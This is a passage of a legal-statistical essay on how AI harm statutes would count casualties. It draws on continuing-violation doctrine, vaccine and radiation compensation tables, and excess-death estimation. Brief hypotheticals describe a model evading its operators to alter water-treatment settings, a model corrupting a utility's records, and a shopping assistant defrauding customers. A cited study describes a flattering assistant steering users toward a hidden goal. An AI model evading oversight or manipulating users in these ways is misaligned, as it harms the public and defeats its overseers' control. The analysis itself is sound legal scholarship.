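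The AI definitions are closer to an operating rule because they cover a developer's "use" of a model as well as its development, and they describe what the model does after release. A court that followed Easterbrook would therefore have some reason to treat a model's continued misconduct as new conduct rather than an aftereffect of the release.

### Counting casualties from a gradual cause

These doctrines all determine how long people have to sue, and a court wouldn't have to follow them when deciding what counts as a "single incident." If it did, a doctrine that gives people more time to sue would not always make a casualty threshold easier to reach. Continuous accrual preserves recent claims but splits the casualties into smaller totals, while the rule on continuing effects gives no extra time but counts the casualties together.

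| Doctrine | Time to sue | Casualties toward the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing violation | Runs from the last act | One total for the whole series |
| Continuous accrual | Runs separately for each act | A separate total for each act |
| Continuing effects | Runs from the finished act | One total, however long the effects last |

(The last row is harsher for pay than for disease. Ledbetter lost money at once, but a person usually has no injury claim until there is an injury, so someone who falls ill ten years after the act may still be able to sue.)

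Suppose a model that runs a water utility's treatment controls evades its operators and keeps altering safety settings. No single change hurts anyone, but together they let contaminants through, and 12 people a year fall seriously ill for eight years. This resembles the harassment in *Morgan*, where the acts amount to a wrong only when taken together. On that view, the changes are one incident with 96 casualties, and the total crosses the threshold in the fifth year.

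If each change instead made a few people ill by itself, the developer could cite *Aryeh* to argue that there were dozens of incidents, none with close to 50 casualties. That argument would have been much harder if California had kept the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct". The developer might also argue that everything followed from one decision to release the model in the first year. This would help it show that a lawsuit was filed too late, but it would also combine all 96 casualties into one incident, so the developer would have trouble making both arguments.

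The example can fall within the definition only because the model evaded control, which is one of the kinds of conduct the statute lists. A model that did the job badly for eight years would usually fall outside the definition, however a court grouped the victims.

Losses from a past intrusion are easier to group into one incident. For example, a model might break into a power company's network in March 2028 and corrupt its maintenance records before the company removes the model within days. Crews who rely on the bad records then skip repairs, and equipment fails for five years. The intrusion is a finished act with continuing effects, so the losses belong to one incident even if the last transformer burns out in 2033. The dispute would be over whether the intrusion caused the later losses, since by then the company would have had years to check its records.

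Many small losses among the users of one product are the hardest to classify. For example, a shopping assistant with no human oversight might cheat 20 million customers out of $60 each over three years, for a total of $1.2 billion. Theft is on the statutory list. The developer could cite *Havens* to argue that the losses are separate incidents, because a lie to one customer takes nothing from another. The customers could answer that one flaw in one model caused every loss. A court would probably be reluctant to find 20 million incidents, but it might well separate losses that came from different versions of the model.

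The same approach doesn't work for small injuries, because only serious injuries count. If 10,000 people each have a mild illness, the total is zero casualties. Repeated small injuries to one person can add up to a serious injury, but that person still counts as only one casualty.

### Stale evidence and open-ended exposure

Combining acts over many years makes a case harder to defend. Ledbetter's claims depended mainly on the conduct of one supervisor, whom she accused of retaliating against her in the early 1980s and again in the mid-1990s. He had died by the time of the trial. The majority thought that a prompt charge might have preserved his account. It also noted that an employer will usually have a record of a denied raise, but evidence of the motive fades.

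Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who dissented from *Morgan*'s holding on hostile environments, worried that a worker could put up with harassment for ten years and sue over all of it in the eleventh. She would have treated each day of harassment as a separate occurrence and barred claims over the old ones, which amounts to continuous accrual.

The Court's earlier statement in *Havens* that concern about staleness "disappears" when a violation continues seems too strong, because the early acts are still old. The California court gave a better answer in *Aryeh*, that a defendant who is still doing wrong has a weak claim to be protected from suit. The *Morgan* majority also pointed out that employers can raise laches, a defense against a plaintiff whose unreasonable delay has harmed the defendant.

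Conversation logs, where an AI company keeps them, are more reliable evidence than a supervisor's memory. But the statutes require developers to keep their unredacted documents for only five years, and companies replace models so often that investigators may be unable to run the version that did the early damage. A developer whose model had seriously hurt 45 people over a decade also couldn't know whether the incident was over.

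Under *Morgan*, an employer's intervention can separate old harassment from new. By analogy, a developer's repair of a model might close one incident, so that later casualties start a new count. This would encourage real repairs, but also cosmetic ones made when the count was just short of the threshold.

A legislature could instead borrow the compromise in the 2009 Act by combining related acts into one incident but counting only the casualties of the last few years. The water utility's total would still pass 50 in the fifth year with a five-year limit, but would never exceed 24 with a two-year limit.

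### Accumulative AI risk

Some researchers argue that gradual harm from AI deserves as much attention as sudden catastrophe. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts two accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the usual "decisive" account, this happens in one overwhelming event, typically the act of a superintelligent system. On the "accumulative" account, smaller harms that people usually treat as matters of ethics or social policy, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, build up until they pass critical thresholds. They wear down a society's ability to cope until an event it could once have survived causes a collapse.

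Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, apply a similar idea to everyday chatbot use. In their main example, someone keeps asking an assistant about conflicts with other people. The assistant agrees too readily, so the user returns and discloses more, and the system could later use those disclosures to steer the user toward a hidden goal. A reviewer who checked each reply separately might find nothing wrong. Li, Jiang and Liu call this blind spot "trajectory neglect" and want companies to test the effects of long histories of use on people.

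The evidence so far is thin, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. One study they cite found that three weeks with a flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real social interactions. A four-week randomized trial found that the types of chatbot use it assigned had no significant effects. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but doing worse may have led them to use it more. No study has shown the full sequence from flattery to disclosure to manipulation.

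The proposal that users should be able to report a harmful pattern without pointing to one offending sentence closely resembles the reasoning about hostile environments in *Morgan*. Even so, most of the harms in this literature would not fit the AI statutes, because narrower opinions, lost privacy and dependence on a chatbot are not deaths, serious injuries or property damage. A suicide after months of conversations would be a death, but the model's conduct would still have to be on the statutory list, and persuading someone to harm themselves is not clearly murder or assault. Grouping harms across users is also an obstacle, because the harm builds up separately in each user's history.

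The collapse Kasirzadeh describes would easily exceed any threshold, but the triggering event would probably count as the single incident the law requires. If that event were a cyberattack by a model, the deaths that followed would count, and the model's developer would be responsible for them. The companies whose products had weakened the society over the previous twenty years would probably not have to report anything.

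## Statutes that presume a cause from the time of onset

Someone who blames a disease on an exposure usually has to prove the connection, and the evidence for a single patient may never be strong enough. Congress has removed that burden for a few groups. It lists the diseases that an exposure might cause and, for many of them, an onset window, which is the period in which symptoms must begin. If a claimant's illness fits the list, the law presumes that the exposure caused it unless the government proves otherwise.

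### The Vaccine Injury Table

In 1986, Congress created a no-fault program for people who say a routine vaccine injured them. They file a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and judicial officers called special masters decide it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). An excise tax on each dose pays for the awards.

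The center of the program is a table of vaccines, injuries and times. These entries come from eCFR's *Vaccine injury table*, as it stood in August 2026:

| Vaccine | Injury | When the first symptom must appear |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza | Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction | Within 4 hours |
| Influenza | Guillain-Barré syndrome (GBS), a paralysis caused by nerve damage | 3 to 42 days |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | Brain inflammation or other brain dysfunction | 5 to 15 days |
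| Rotavirus | A bowel obstruction called intussusception | 1 to 21 days |
| Measles, in people with weak immune systems | Measles from the vaccine virus | Within 12 months, or at any time if a laboratory identifies the vaccine strain |
| Chickenpox | Shingles from the vaccine virus | At any time, but a laboratory must identify the vaccine strain |

Suppose someone gets a flu shot on October 1 and notices weakness in both legs on October 20. The claim goes through these steps:

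1. The Table must list the injury for that vaccine. It lists GBS for flu vaccine.
2. The illness must meet the Table's medical definition. For the common forms of GBS, this includes weakness on both sides, poor reflexes, and a low point between 12 hours and 28 days after the first symptom. There must be no likelier diagnosis.
3. The first symptom must fall inside the onset window. October 20 is day 19, so it does.
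4. The injury must be serious enough. Its effects must last more than six months, or it must lead to death or to a hospital stay with surgery.
5. The law then presumes that the vaccine caused the illness.
6. The government can rebut the presumption by showing that something else, such as an infection, more likely than not caused the illness. It isn't enough to say that the cause is unknown.

The window applies only to the first symptom, so if this patient dies of complications two years later, the death still qualifies. The thirty-day rules for road and air accidents would exclude it.

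### Claims outside the Table

If the weakness had begun on November 20, day 50, the law would not presume that the vaccine caused the illness, and the patient would have to prove it. The test for that proof comes from *Althen v. Secretary of Health and Human Services*, a 2005 decision by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for these cases. The claimant needs a medical theory of how the vaccine could cause the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect showing that it did so here, and an onset time that fits, so timing counts as evidence but can't prove the case alone.

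The Table can therefore treat the same disease differently depending on the vaccine. One claimant, Winkler, developed GBS after a combined shot against tetanus, diphtheria and whooping cough. The Table doesn't list GBS for that vaccine, so the Federal Circuit (2023) applied the *Althen* test. In *White v. HHS* (2025), the same court upheld findings that another claimant had failed to prove either the medical theory or the timing.

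Special masters and judges had decided 26,670 petitions from the start of the program to August 1, 2026. Claimants received money in 13,310 of them, and the program had paid out about $5.6 billion, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which runs the program. A higher share of recent petitions has succeeded. About 85% of those decided between mid-June 2024 and the end of November 2025 led to compensation, according to Pearlman's *Report from the Department of Justice* (2025) to the program's advisory commission.

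These awards are not a count of vaccine injuries. About 60% come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the harm. Both sides may settle to save time or avoid the risk of losing. Some of the remaining awards rest on the presumption, which can be wrong in a particular case.

A separate program covers vaccines and drugs used in a pandemic, and it has paid far fewer people. By June 1, 2026, people had filed 14,760 claims, mostly over Covid-19, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Officials had decided 8,004 of these claims and found 149 eligible. They denied some of the others because medical records were missing, so the number of eligible claims doesn't measure how often the products caused harm either.

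### How the government chooses a window

Congress wrote the first Table. The Secretary can now change its injuries and onset times by regulation, after consulting the advisory commission and allowing at least 180 days for public comment.

HRSA's *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2017), the notice of the last major revision, describes the evidence the government used, starting with a 2012 review by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health. The review covered 158 pairings of a vaccine with a possible harm, and for 135 of them the evidence was too weak to say whether the vaccine caused the harm. The commission's policy is that the Table should favor claimants where possible when there is credible evidence on both sides.

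The 2015 proposal for that revision, available on GovInfo, explains individual windows. The window for GBS starts at three days because the immune reaction that damages the nerves takes at least that long to produce symptoms. It ends at 42 days, matching the six-week period used in studies of earlier vaccines. The 1976 swine flu vaccine made GBS 9.2 times as likely during those weeks. A combined analysis of 23 million people who received the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine found 1.6 extra cases per million. The 42-day limit therefore probably depends partly on how long researchers had chosen to look for cases.

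No study had shown that current seasonal flu vaccines cause GBS. The department added GBS anyway, partly because the vaccine changes every year and nobody was likely to repeat such a large study for each version. It acknowledged that this would mean "compensation for numerous instances of GBS that are not vaccine-related."

Other windows are based on much less data. For measles in people with weak immune systems, the department extended the window from six months to twelve, relying on a few case reports in which a rare brain disease began between 8 days and 11 months after infection or vaccination. For chickenpox that spreads through the body after vaccination, it chose 7 to 42 days, although one report described an onset up to 87 days later. A late case like that can still qualify, because the window doesn't apply if a laboratory test finds the vaccine strain. The department has also shortened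 a window, cutting the one for anaphylaxis from 24 hours to 4 in 1995.

### Missed cases and false ones

A longer window includes more of the people an exposure hurt, but also more people who would have become ill anyway. The proposal cites a background rate for GBS of 0.87 cases per million adults in any six weeks. At that rate, 10 million vaccinated adults would have about 1.45 cases a week even if the vaccine caused none.

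Suppose the vaccine causes another 20 cases, and 16 of them begin within six weeks, the same rate as in 2009. The rest of the timing is invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, every window starts on the day of vaccination.

| Window | Vaccine cases included | Vaccine cases missed | Unrelated cases included | Total counted | Share caused by the vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 12.9 | 78% |
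| 4 weeks | 14 | 6 | 5.8 | 19.8 | 71% |
| 6 weeks | 16 | 4 | 8.7 | 24.7 | 65% |
| 12 weeks | 19 | 1 | 17.4 | 36.4 | 52% |
| 26 weeks | 20 | 0 | 37.7 | 57.7 | 35% |

(The last column is the attributable fraction that courts use in toxic tort cases.)

Extending the window from six weeks to twelve covers three more victims and about nine patients whose illness has another cause. A compensation program may reasonably accept that because those patients are seriously ill too and the cost is spread over millions of doses.

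The same generosity is a problem for a casualty threshold. With a 26-week window, the count passes 50 even though the vaccine hurt only 20 people. The four-week window gives almost exactly the right total, but only by luck, because it misses six victims and includes about six people the vaccine didn't hurt.

A regulator that knows the background rate can avoid this by using a long window and subtracting the unrelated cases expected in it, as with the extra cancers in the contaminated town. Subtracting 37.7 from 57.7 leaves 20 cases, give or take about six. A compensation program can't do the same, because it has to decide which patients to pay.

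A minimum wait excludes far fewer genuine cases than a maximum. Ruling out GBS that begins on the first day after vaccination removes a few unrelated cases and should lose no genuine ones, provided that a vaccine can't cause GBS that quickly.

### Radiation from weapons tests and uranium

The United States carried out nearly 200 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1945 and 1962, according to the Department of Justice's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*. The 1990 Act, known as RECA, makes one-time payments to people who developed certain diseases after living downwind of the tests, taking part in them, or working in the uranium industry.

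A downwinder's eligibility depends on where they lived, when they lived there, and what disease they later developed. They don't have to show a radiation dose or prove that fallout caused the disease. Before 2025, the law generally required two years in listed counties of Utah, Nevada or Arizona between January 1951 and October 1958, or presence there throughout July 1962. These dates follow the testing schedule.

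The Act also required leukemia to start at least two years after first exposure, and most other listed cancers at least five years after. Someone who moved to southern Utah in 1953 and developed breast cancer in 1957 would not qualify, but would if the cancer had started in 1960. These minimums roughly match findings among survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, where extra leukemias appeared within a few years and other cancers later.

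The program stopped taking claims in June 2024. It had paid out about $2.7 billion by the time Congress revived it in July 2025 with a new claims deadline of December 31, 2027. The trust fund ends a year later, according to KTOO's *Compensation program for health damage from Alaska weapons tests is extended* (2025). The revival cut the residence requirement for downwinders to one year and added New Mexico, where the first test took place. Payments to downwinders rose from $50,000 to $100,000, according to the guide *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program (RESEP)*.

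Congress also added people who had lived in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Alaska and Kentucky near waste from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Legis1 reports more than 23,000 claims from this group, but that figure needs confirming because the same article names the wrong president as the law's signer. A 2026 bill described by Representative Moylan's office (2026) would widen eligibility further.

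RECA sets no general maximum latency for these cancers, but its filing deadline acts as one. Someone exposed in July 1962 whose cancer appears in 2026 can still claim, 64 years later. If the same cancer appears in 2028, the claim will be too late. Stone (2025), in the University of Cincinnati Law Review, objects that the temporary design leaves survivors repeatedly unsure whether Congress will renew the program. The design is also hardest on people whose cancers take longest to develop, however promptly they file.

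### Agent Orange

Presumptions for veterans are older than either program. In 1921, Congress presumed that tuberculosis and some mental illnesses came from military service if they occurred within two years of discharge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Veterans Affairs*.

The Agent Orange Act of 1991 applied this approach to a herbicide that American forces had sprayed in Vietnam. Few veterans could show how much of it had reached them, so the law presumes exposure as well as cause. A veteran who served in Vietnam between January 9, 1962, and May 7, 1975, counts as exposed unless affirmative evidence shows otherwise. If the veteran develops a listed disease, the government presumes that service caused it and pays disability compensation, unless the government can prove another cause.

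Some of the listed diseases have short time limits. Chloracne, a skin disease that dioxins cause, and porphyria cutanea tarda, which makes the skin blister, must become at least 10% disabling within a year of the veteran's last covered service. The current text on GovInfo has no time limit for lymphomas, respiratory cancers or most soft-tissue sarcomas.

When respiratory cancers joined the list in 1994, the presumption applied only if the cancer appeared within 30 years of the veteran's leaving Vietnam. A veteran who left in 1968 was covered for lung cancer that developed in 1997 but not in 1999. By 2001, the window had closed for everyone who had left before 1971. Congress removed the limit from January 2002 and asked for a scientific review. The reviewers reported in 2004 that they could not establish when the risk ended.

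This seems the right result, because the cutoff was based on a lack of data about later cancers. A study that follows workers for 30 years can detect cancers only within that time, so it can't show that they stop afterward.

The test for adding diseases is also fairly generous. Congress required a "positive association" between herbicides and a disease, meaning that the credible evidence for a link was at least as strong as the evidence against it. In 1985, the Veterans Administration had required proof of cause and effect and accepted only one disease, chloracne, according to NVLSP (2022), a legal services group for veterans. A federal court rejected that approach in 1989.

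Deciding which veterans had been exposed caused as much trouble as deciding which diseases to cover. For years, the government presumed exposure only for veterans who had set foot in Vietnam or served on its rivers, which excluded sailors on ships offshore, as the Congressional Research Service's *Veterans Exposed to Agent Orange* explains. In 2019, Congress extended the presumption to many of those sailors.

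The PACT Act of 2022, which also reopened the Camp Lejeune claims, added more places, including Thailand and Guam, and two more conditions, one of which was hypertension. Nearly half of American adults have high blood pressure, and the share is higher among people old enough to have served in Vietnam, so many of the veterans who qualify would have had it anyway. The Act also created presumptions for veterans exposed to smoke from burning waste in later wars. By May 2024, the government had granted more than a million claims under the Act as a whole.

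### The World Trade Center program

The World Trade Center Health Program measures its minimum latencies from a patient's first September 11 exposure to the first diagnosis of the cancer, according to the CDC, its parent agency. A doctor still has to find that the exposure was substantially likely to have been a significant factor in the cancer, so meeting the minimum doesn't create a presumption of cause.

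Besides the minimums that Howard explained in 2012, CDC (2015) gives minimum latencies of 2.5 years for thyroid cancer and one year for most childhood cancers. The program has continued to add diseases to its list, including uterine cancer in January 2023, and its administrator revised the latency paper again in March 2025, according to CDC's *Policies and Procedures*.

There is no maximum, so a cancer that appears in 2045 could still qualify.

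| Program and disease | Clock starts | Earliest onset accepted | Latest onset accepted | Who set the times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines: GBS after a flu shot | Vaccination | 3 days | 42 days | Health Secretary |
| RECA: leukemia | First exposure | 2 years | None, but claims close at the end of 2027 | Congress |
| Agent Orange: chloracne | Last covered service | None | 1 year | Congress |
| Agent Orange: lung cancer | Last covered service | None | None since 2002 | Congress |
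| World Trade Center: leukemia | First exposure | 146 days | None | Program administrator |

RECA and the World Trade Center program set different minimum times between first exposure and the onset of leukemia, although both drew on research into radiation. A leukemia that began one year after first exposure would be too early under RECA but not under the World Trade Center program, partly because that program's administrator was deliberately generous.

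### Using a presumption to count casualties

The vaccine program dates an injury by its first symptom, and this rule would also work well for the AI statutes, which count serious injuries as well as deaths. The program's severity test could help too, since none of the AI statutes defines a "serious" injury. A regulator could apply the test's standard of six months of lasting effects without asking anyone to judge how bad an illness feels. But for survivors who didn't have surgery, nobody would know whether the injury counted until six months had passed. The regulator could then date the injury back to its first symptom, even though a developer could not have known on that day that it would count.

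The rule for vaccine strains is probably the most useful for an engineered virus. If laboratories can recognize the virus by its genetic sequence, they can link a patient to the release whether the illness begins after a week or after two years, so the regulator doesn't need an onset window. The approach is less promising for chemicals, because the body may have cleared a poison long before a cancer appears.

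When the agent is unknown, regulators have no onset window to put in the table. Researchers could set a window for GBS because they knew which vaccine people had received, on what day, and how common the disease was without the vaccine. In the hypothetical case of the poisoned reservoir, the first victim falls ill about four years after the release, and investigators don't identify the compound for another five years. A regulator who borrowed RECA's five-year minimum in the meantime would exclude that victim because the illness began too early.

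Using the first cases to set a window would also be risky. The people already ill when investigators look are those with the shortest latencies, so a window based on them will close too soon. Early estimates of the time from HIV infection to AIDS were too short for this reason. A provisional window would need to be long at first and reviewed regularly as more cases appear.

The vaccine program normally gives people three years from the first symptom to file, but if a new Table helps their claim, they get two years from the change, for injuries that occurred up to eight years before it. Applying a new table to old injuries is generous when a fund is compensating people, but harder to justify when a developer faces a penalty. The revision could raise a past casualty count from 40 to 60 and create a violation that nobody could have identified at the time. A legislature could let the revised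 table change the official count without making the developer liable for the period before the revision.

The presumption would also be harder to rebut. A vaccine petitioner has to hand over medical records, which the government can search for another cause. A casualty count has no claimants to supply records, and without those records a developer would have little chance of disproving 51 separate cases. A statute that presumed the cause of each illness would need to let the developer respond in some other way, such as by showing that the disease was no more common in the exposed town than elsewhere.

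## Confirmed deaths and excess deaths in a pandemic

The vaccine program decides each claim from one person's medical records. In a pandemic, many people die without a test or even a death certificate, so officials count the dead in two ways. A *confirmed death* is an identified person's death attributed to the disease by a certificate, a test or an official finding. *Excess mortality* is the number of deaths from all causes in a period minus the number expected without the pandemic. It includes people who were never tested, but it doesn't show which people the pandemic killed.

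For Covid-19, confirmed deaths and excess deaths are each more than 100,000 times the threshold. The choice between the two counts matters for a small outbreak, for the date on which deaths crossed the threshold, and for a case about only some of a pandemic's deaths.

### What a certificate or a test shows

A doctor filling in a death certificate normally records the disease or injury that led to the death and any conditions that contributed. Someone with a mild Covid-19 infection who dies in a car crash has died *with* the disease but not *from* it. To track the disease, the World Health Organization (WHO) counts a death that follows a compatible illness in a confirmed or probable case, unless there is a clear alternative cause such as trauma, so someone has to assess each case.

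England first used a quicker method. Public Health England matched its list of everyone who had ever tested positive against death records and counted every match (UKHSA, *Behind the headlines*, 2020). The total therefore included a person who tested positive in March, recovered, and died of cancer in July. The error grew as the first wave faded, because more people had once tested positive while fewer were dying of the disease. Heneghan and Oke (2020), in *Public Health England has changed its definition of deaths*, found that the old method gave 2,086 deaths for July 2020, while counting only deaths within 28 days of a positive test gave 574.

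On August 12, 2020, all four UK nations adopted the 28-day limit for their daily figures. This removed 5,377 deaths from England's total, which fell from 42,072 to 36,695. The Jersey Evening Post gave three totals for the whole UK at about that date:

| What counts as a Covid-19 death | UK total |
|---|---|
| Death within 28 days of a positive test | 41,329 |
| Any death after a positive test | 46,706 |
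| Death with Covid-19 on the certificate | 56,800 |

The certificate total is the highest mainly because many people who died of Covid-19 early on never had a test.

Public Health England had reviewed 41,598 deaths before the change and found that 88% came within 28 days. Of the 4,219 deaths it listed as outside the limit, 54% had Covid-19 on the certificate. The new rule therefore excluded many deaths that a doctor had linked to the disease, while it would still count a death in a car crash on day 10. That was acceptable for a figure meant to track the epidemic from day to day. The agency also introduced a second measure, which included deaths within 60 days and any later death with Covid-19 on the certificate. This measure removed only 1,668 deaths from England's total, and it seems a better model for a statute because a late death can still count if a doctor has linked it to the disease.

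In a case under one of the AI statutes, 51 certificates would be good evidence. Each has a name, a date and a doctor's opinion about the cause, and the developer can challenge them one at a time. A positive test followed by a death proves much less. A 28-day limit could also decide a close case. If an outbreak followed the English pattern, 55 deaths after a positive test would shrink to 48. (If the statutes pool deaths with serious injuries, most of the missing seven would probably count anyway, because they had been seriously ill.)

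Usable death certificates are scarce in much of the world. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that only a fifth of the roughly 61 million deaths in 2023 have meaningful information about the cause. If deaths abroad count toward the threshold, the confirmed count for an outbreak in a country with poor records could stay low long after the true toll passed 50.

### How to calculate an excess

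The excess is the sum, over every week t of the event, of observed deaths D minus expected deaths B:

excess = Σ (D_t − B_t)

Observed deaths come from registries. Expected deaths, also called the baseline, come from a model, and most disputes are about that model. Karlinsky and Kobak (2021), in *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used a simple one for 103 countries and territories. They fitted this equation to each country's deaths from 2015 to 2019:

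D(t, Y) = α_t + β·Y + ε

Here Y is the year, α_t sets the level for each week of the year and so captures winter peaks, β is the yearly trend, and ε is random variation. The baseline for 2020 is α_t + β·2020.

Ignoring the trend can change the estimate of excess deaths a lot. Russia's monthly deaths had been falling by about 2,300 a year, so the model expected some 7,000 fewer deaths a month in 2020 than the average for the previous five years. Using that average as the baseline would have missed about 7,000 excess deaths a month.

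The estimate is uncertain because the baseline may be wrong and because deaths vary from week to week even in normal times. Karlinsky and Kobak combined both sources of error into a standard error, which is the typical size of the mistake, and treated an excess smaller than two standard errors as indistinguishable from zero. Aruba had reported about 50 Covid-19 deaths by the end of 2020. Its excess was also about 50, but the standard error was 30, so by this rule the excess could not be distinguished from zero. By June 2021, Finland had reported about 960 Covid-19 deaths and had an excess of 410 with a standard error of 680. Denmark had reported about 2,500, yet its total deaths were slightly below the baseline.

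### Why 51 deaths can disappear

Suppose the expected number of deaths in a state is 1,000 a week, with a standard error of 30. At American death rates, the state would have roughly six million people. If 1,060 people die each week for four weeks, the excess is 240. If each week's error is independent of the others, the four-week standard error is 30 × √4 = 60, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 118. The true excess is then probably between 122 and 358, well above the threshold.

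Now suppose an outbreak kills 51 people instead. The table shows whether they would stand out from ordinary variation.

| Population and period | Standard error | 95% margin | Would 51 deaths stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state, all deaths in one week | 30 | ±59 | No |
| The state, four weeks, independent errors | 60 | ±118 | No |
| The state, four weeks, same error every week | 120 | ±235 | No |
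| The state, one year, independent errors | 216 | ±424 | No |
| A town that expects 10 deaths a week, four weeks | 6 | ±12 | Yes |

The third row accounts for the fact that weekly errors often aren't independent. If the model's estimate of expected deaths is 30 too low one week, it will probably be about as low the next week, and the errors add up instead of partly canceling. If the errors were fully shared across weeks, even the excess of 240 would be barely detectable. Karlinsky and Kobak acknowledged that their margins assume independence.

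Counting deaths over a longer period makes a small outbreak harder to detect, because it adds random variation but no more victims. Counting them in a smaller population helps, if investigators know which town to look at.

The usual civil standard, more likely than not, is lower than 95% confidence, but the method still doesn't work for small outbreaks. With no outbreak at all, the state would have an excess of 51 or more deaths in about one four-week period out of five. Real spikes can also have other causes. In the last full week of August 2020, England and Wales registered 791 more deaths than the five-year average, but ONS (2020), the UK's statistics office, said that Covid-19 wasn't driving the rise. The regulator would need separate evidence of an outbreak before it could conclude anything from an excess of this size.

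### Why expert estimates of the Covid-19 toll differ

The best-known global estimate of excess deaths comes from *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022), which puts the total for 2020 and 2021 at 14.83 million, with a range of 13.23 to 16.58 million. Governments had reported 5.42 million Covid-19 deaths for those years.

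Part of the range comes from missing data. Only 100 countries had monthly national figures for deaths from all causes. For most of the others, the researchers predicted deaths from information such as income, temperature and the share of Covid-19 tests that were positive. For India, they extrapolated from 17 of its 36 states and territories and estimated 4.74 million excess deaths (range 3.31 to 6.45 million). India had reported 481,000 Covid-19 deaths, and its health ministry said it "strongly objects to use of mathematical models" for this purpose, according to Michigan Public (2022). An AI developer could make the same objection in court, but it would be weaker in a country that registers nearly every death, because only the baseline of expected deaths would depend on a model.

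The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation used a different method from WHO's in *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022). It combined six baseline models, giving more weight to those that better predicted data held back for testing. It estimated about 18 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, three million more than WHO.

Germany shows how much a baseline can matter even where records are good. WHO had scaled up Germany's death counts for 2016 to 2018 because it judged them incomplete, which made deaths appear to dip suddenly in 2019. The flexible curve in its model followed that dip downward, so WHO underestimated expected deaths for 2020 and 2021 and overestimated the excess. With the original counts and a straight trend line, the excess fell from 195,000 to 122,000. In Sweden, WHO had scaled up the 2019 count unnecessarily, and the correction raised the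 excess from 11,300 to 13,400. Jon Wakefield, who led the modeling, said the team realized "almost straight away" that there was a problem, the University of Washington reports.

The first German estimate ranged from 161,000 to 229,000 excess deaths, and the corrected one from 101,000 to 143,000. The ranges don't overlap, so the published margins left out the risk of choosing the wrong model. A court that accepted the first range would have been confident in an estimate that the researchers soon withdrew. An error like this couldn't change whether Germany passed a threshold of 50 deaths, but it could easily do so for an outbreak with an estimated excess of 80.

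The newest global figures, from WHO's 2026 report, extend the period to 2020 through 2023 and put excess deaths at 22.1 million, compared with 7.0 million reported Covid-19 deaths. The estimate for 2021 is still about 10.4 million, but the one for 2020 seems to have fallen. The 2022 paper put deaths in 2020 at 8.0% above expectations, while the new report puts them at 6.2%, which implies about a million fewer excess deaths. More changes are likely. Countries had registered only about 45% of deaths from 2020 to 2023, partly because of reporting delays, according to *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates* (2025). That demographic study is the latest in a series that replaces all its earlier estimates with each new round.

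An excess count can also fall without any errors being corrected. If a disease kills many people who would have died within a year or two anyway, deaths later drop below the baseline, and a total that includes those later years shrinks. Demographers call this mortality displacement, and Chen et al. (2026) looked for it in national death records from 2023 and 2024. Because of displacement, an event could cross the threshold in its first year and drop back below it in its third. A list of confirmed deaths shrinks only if someone finds mistakes in it or changes the counting rule, as the UK did.

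A longer counting window can only add victims to a count of confirmed deaths, but in an estimate of excess deaths it also adds random variation and possibly later periods when fewer people die than expected. A legislature that wanted to use excess deaths would therefore probably need to close the window soon after the outbreak ended.

### Deaths the disease did not directly cause

Karlinsky and Kobak divided excess deaths into five components: deaths from the infection itself, deaths because hospitals were overwhelmed, changes in deaths from other diseases, changes in deaths from accidents and violence, and deaths from unrelated events such as wars and heat waves. Some of these components can be negative. Australia had 3,700 fewer deaths than expected and New Zealand 1,900 fewer, probably because lockdowns and distancing also stopped flu from spreading.

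Researchers concluded that infections accounted for most of the excess deaths in most countries. When weekly deaths in Belgium roughly doubled during the first wave, reported Covid-19 deaths accounted for nearly all of the increase, so few of the extra deaths could have been due to overwhelmed hospitals. Peru's excess deaths were 2.7 times its official Covid-19 toll until the government broadened its definition of a Covid-19 death in 2021. The two figures were then about equal, so most of the deaths that might have seemed indirect were from infections that officials had missed. *Mixed effects modelling of excess mortality and COVID-19 lockdowns in Thailand* cites an estimate that 83% of the 375,235 excess deaths in the United States in 2020 were directly due to the pandemic and 17% were due to indirect effects.

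WHO now attributes more of the excess to indirect deaths. Down To Earth's *For every reported death, there were around two additional excess deaths* (2026) quotes WHO's report as saying that strained health care appears to have caused a high proportion of the additional deaths in 2021, while the widening gap after 2022 increasingly reflects missed infections. Both views could be right, because Karlinsky and Kobak had little data from Africa and South Asia, where hospitals had less spare capacity.

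Under the AI statutes, indirect deaths count only if they arise from the incident. The case for counting a death is strong when a patient dies because victims of the outbreak have filled every intensive care bed. It is weaker when someone dies of cancer three years after a hospital canceled their screening during a lockdown. The government's decision to lock down and the hospital's decision to cancel both came between the release and the death, and a developer would argue that nobody could have foreseen that chain of events.

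An excess count can also be too low, because the response to an outbreak may prevent deaths from other causes. If an outbreak kills 80 people and the lockdown that follows prevents 40 deaths from flu and traffic accidents, the excess is 40, which is below the threshold. The statutes don't subtract lives saved from deaths caused, so the regulator should be able to count all 80, but an excess count can't separate those deaths from the 40 that were prevented.

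### Proving deaths without names

In the example with 240 excess deaths, there is a more than 99% chance that the true excess is above 50 if the weekly errors are independent. That could in principle be enough to show that the threshold was met, since the statutes don't require anyone to name the dead. Governments have accepted excess-death estimates for official purposes, as Puerto Rico did after Hurricane Maria.

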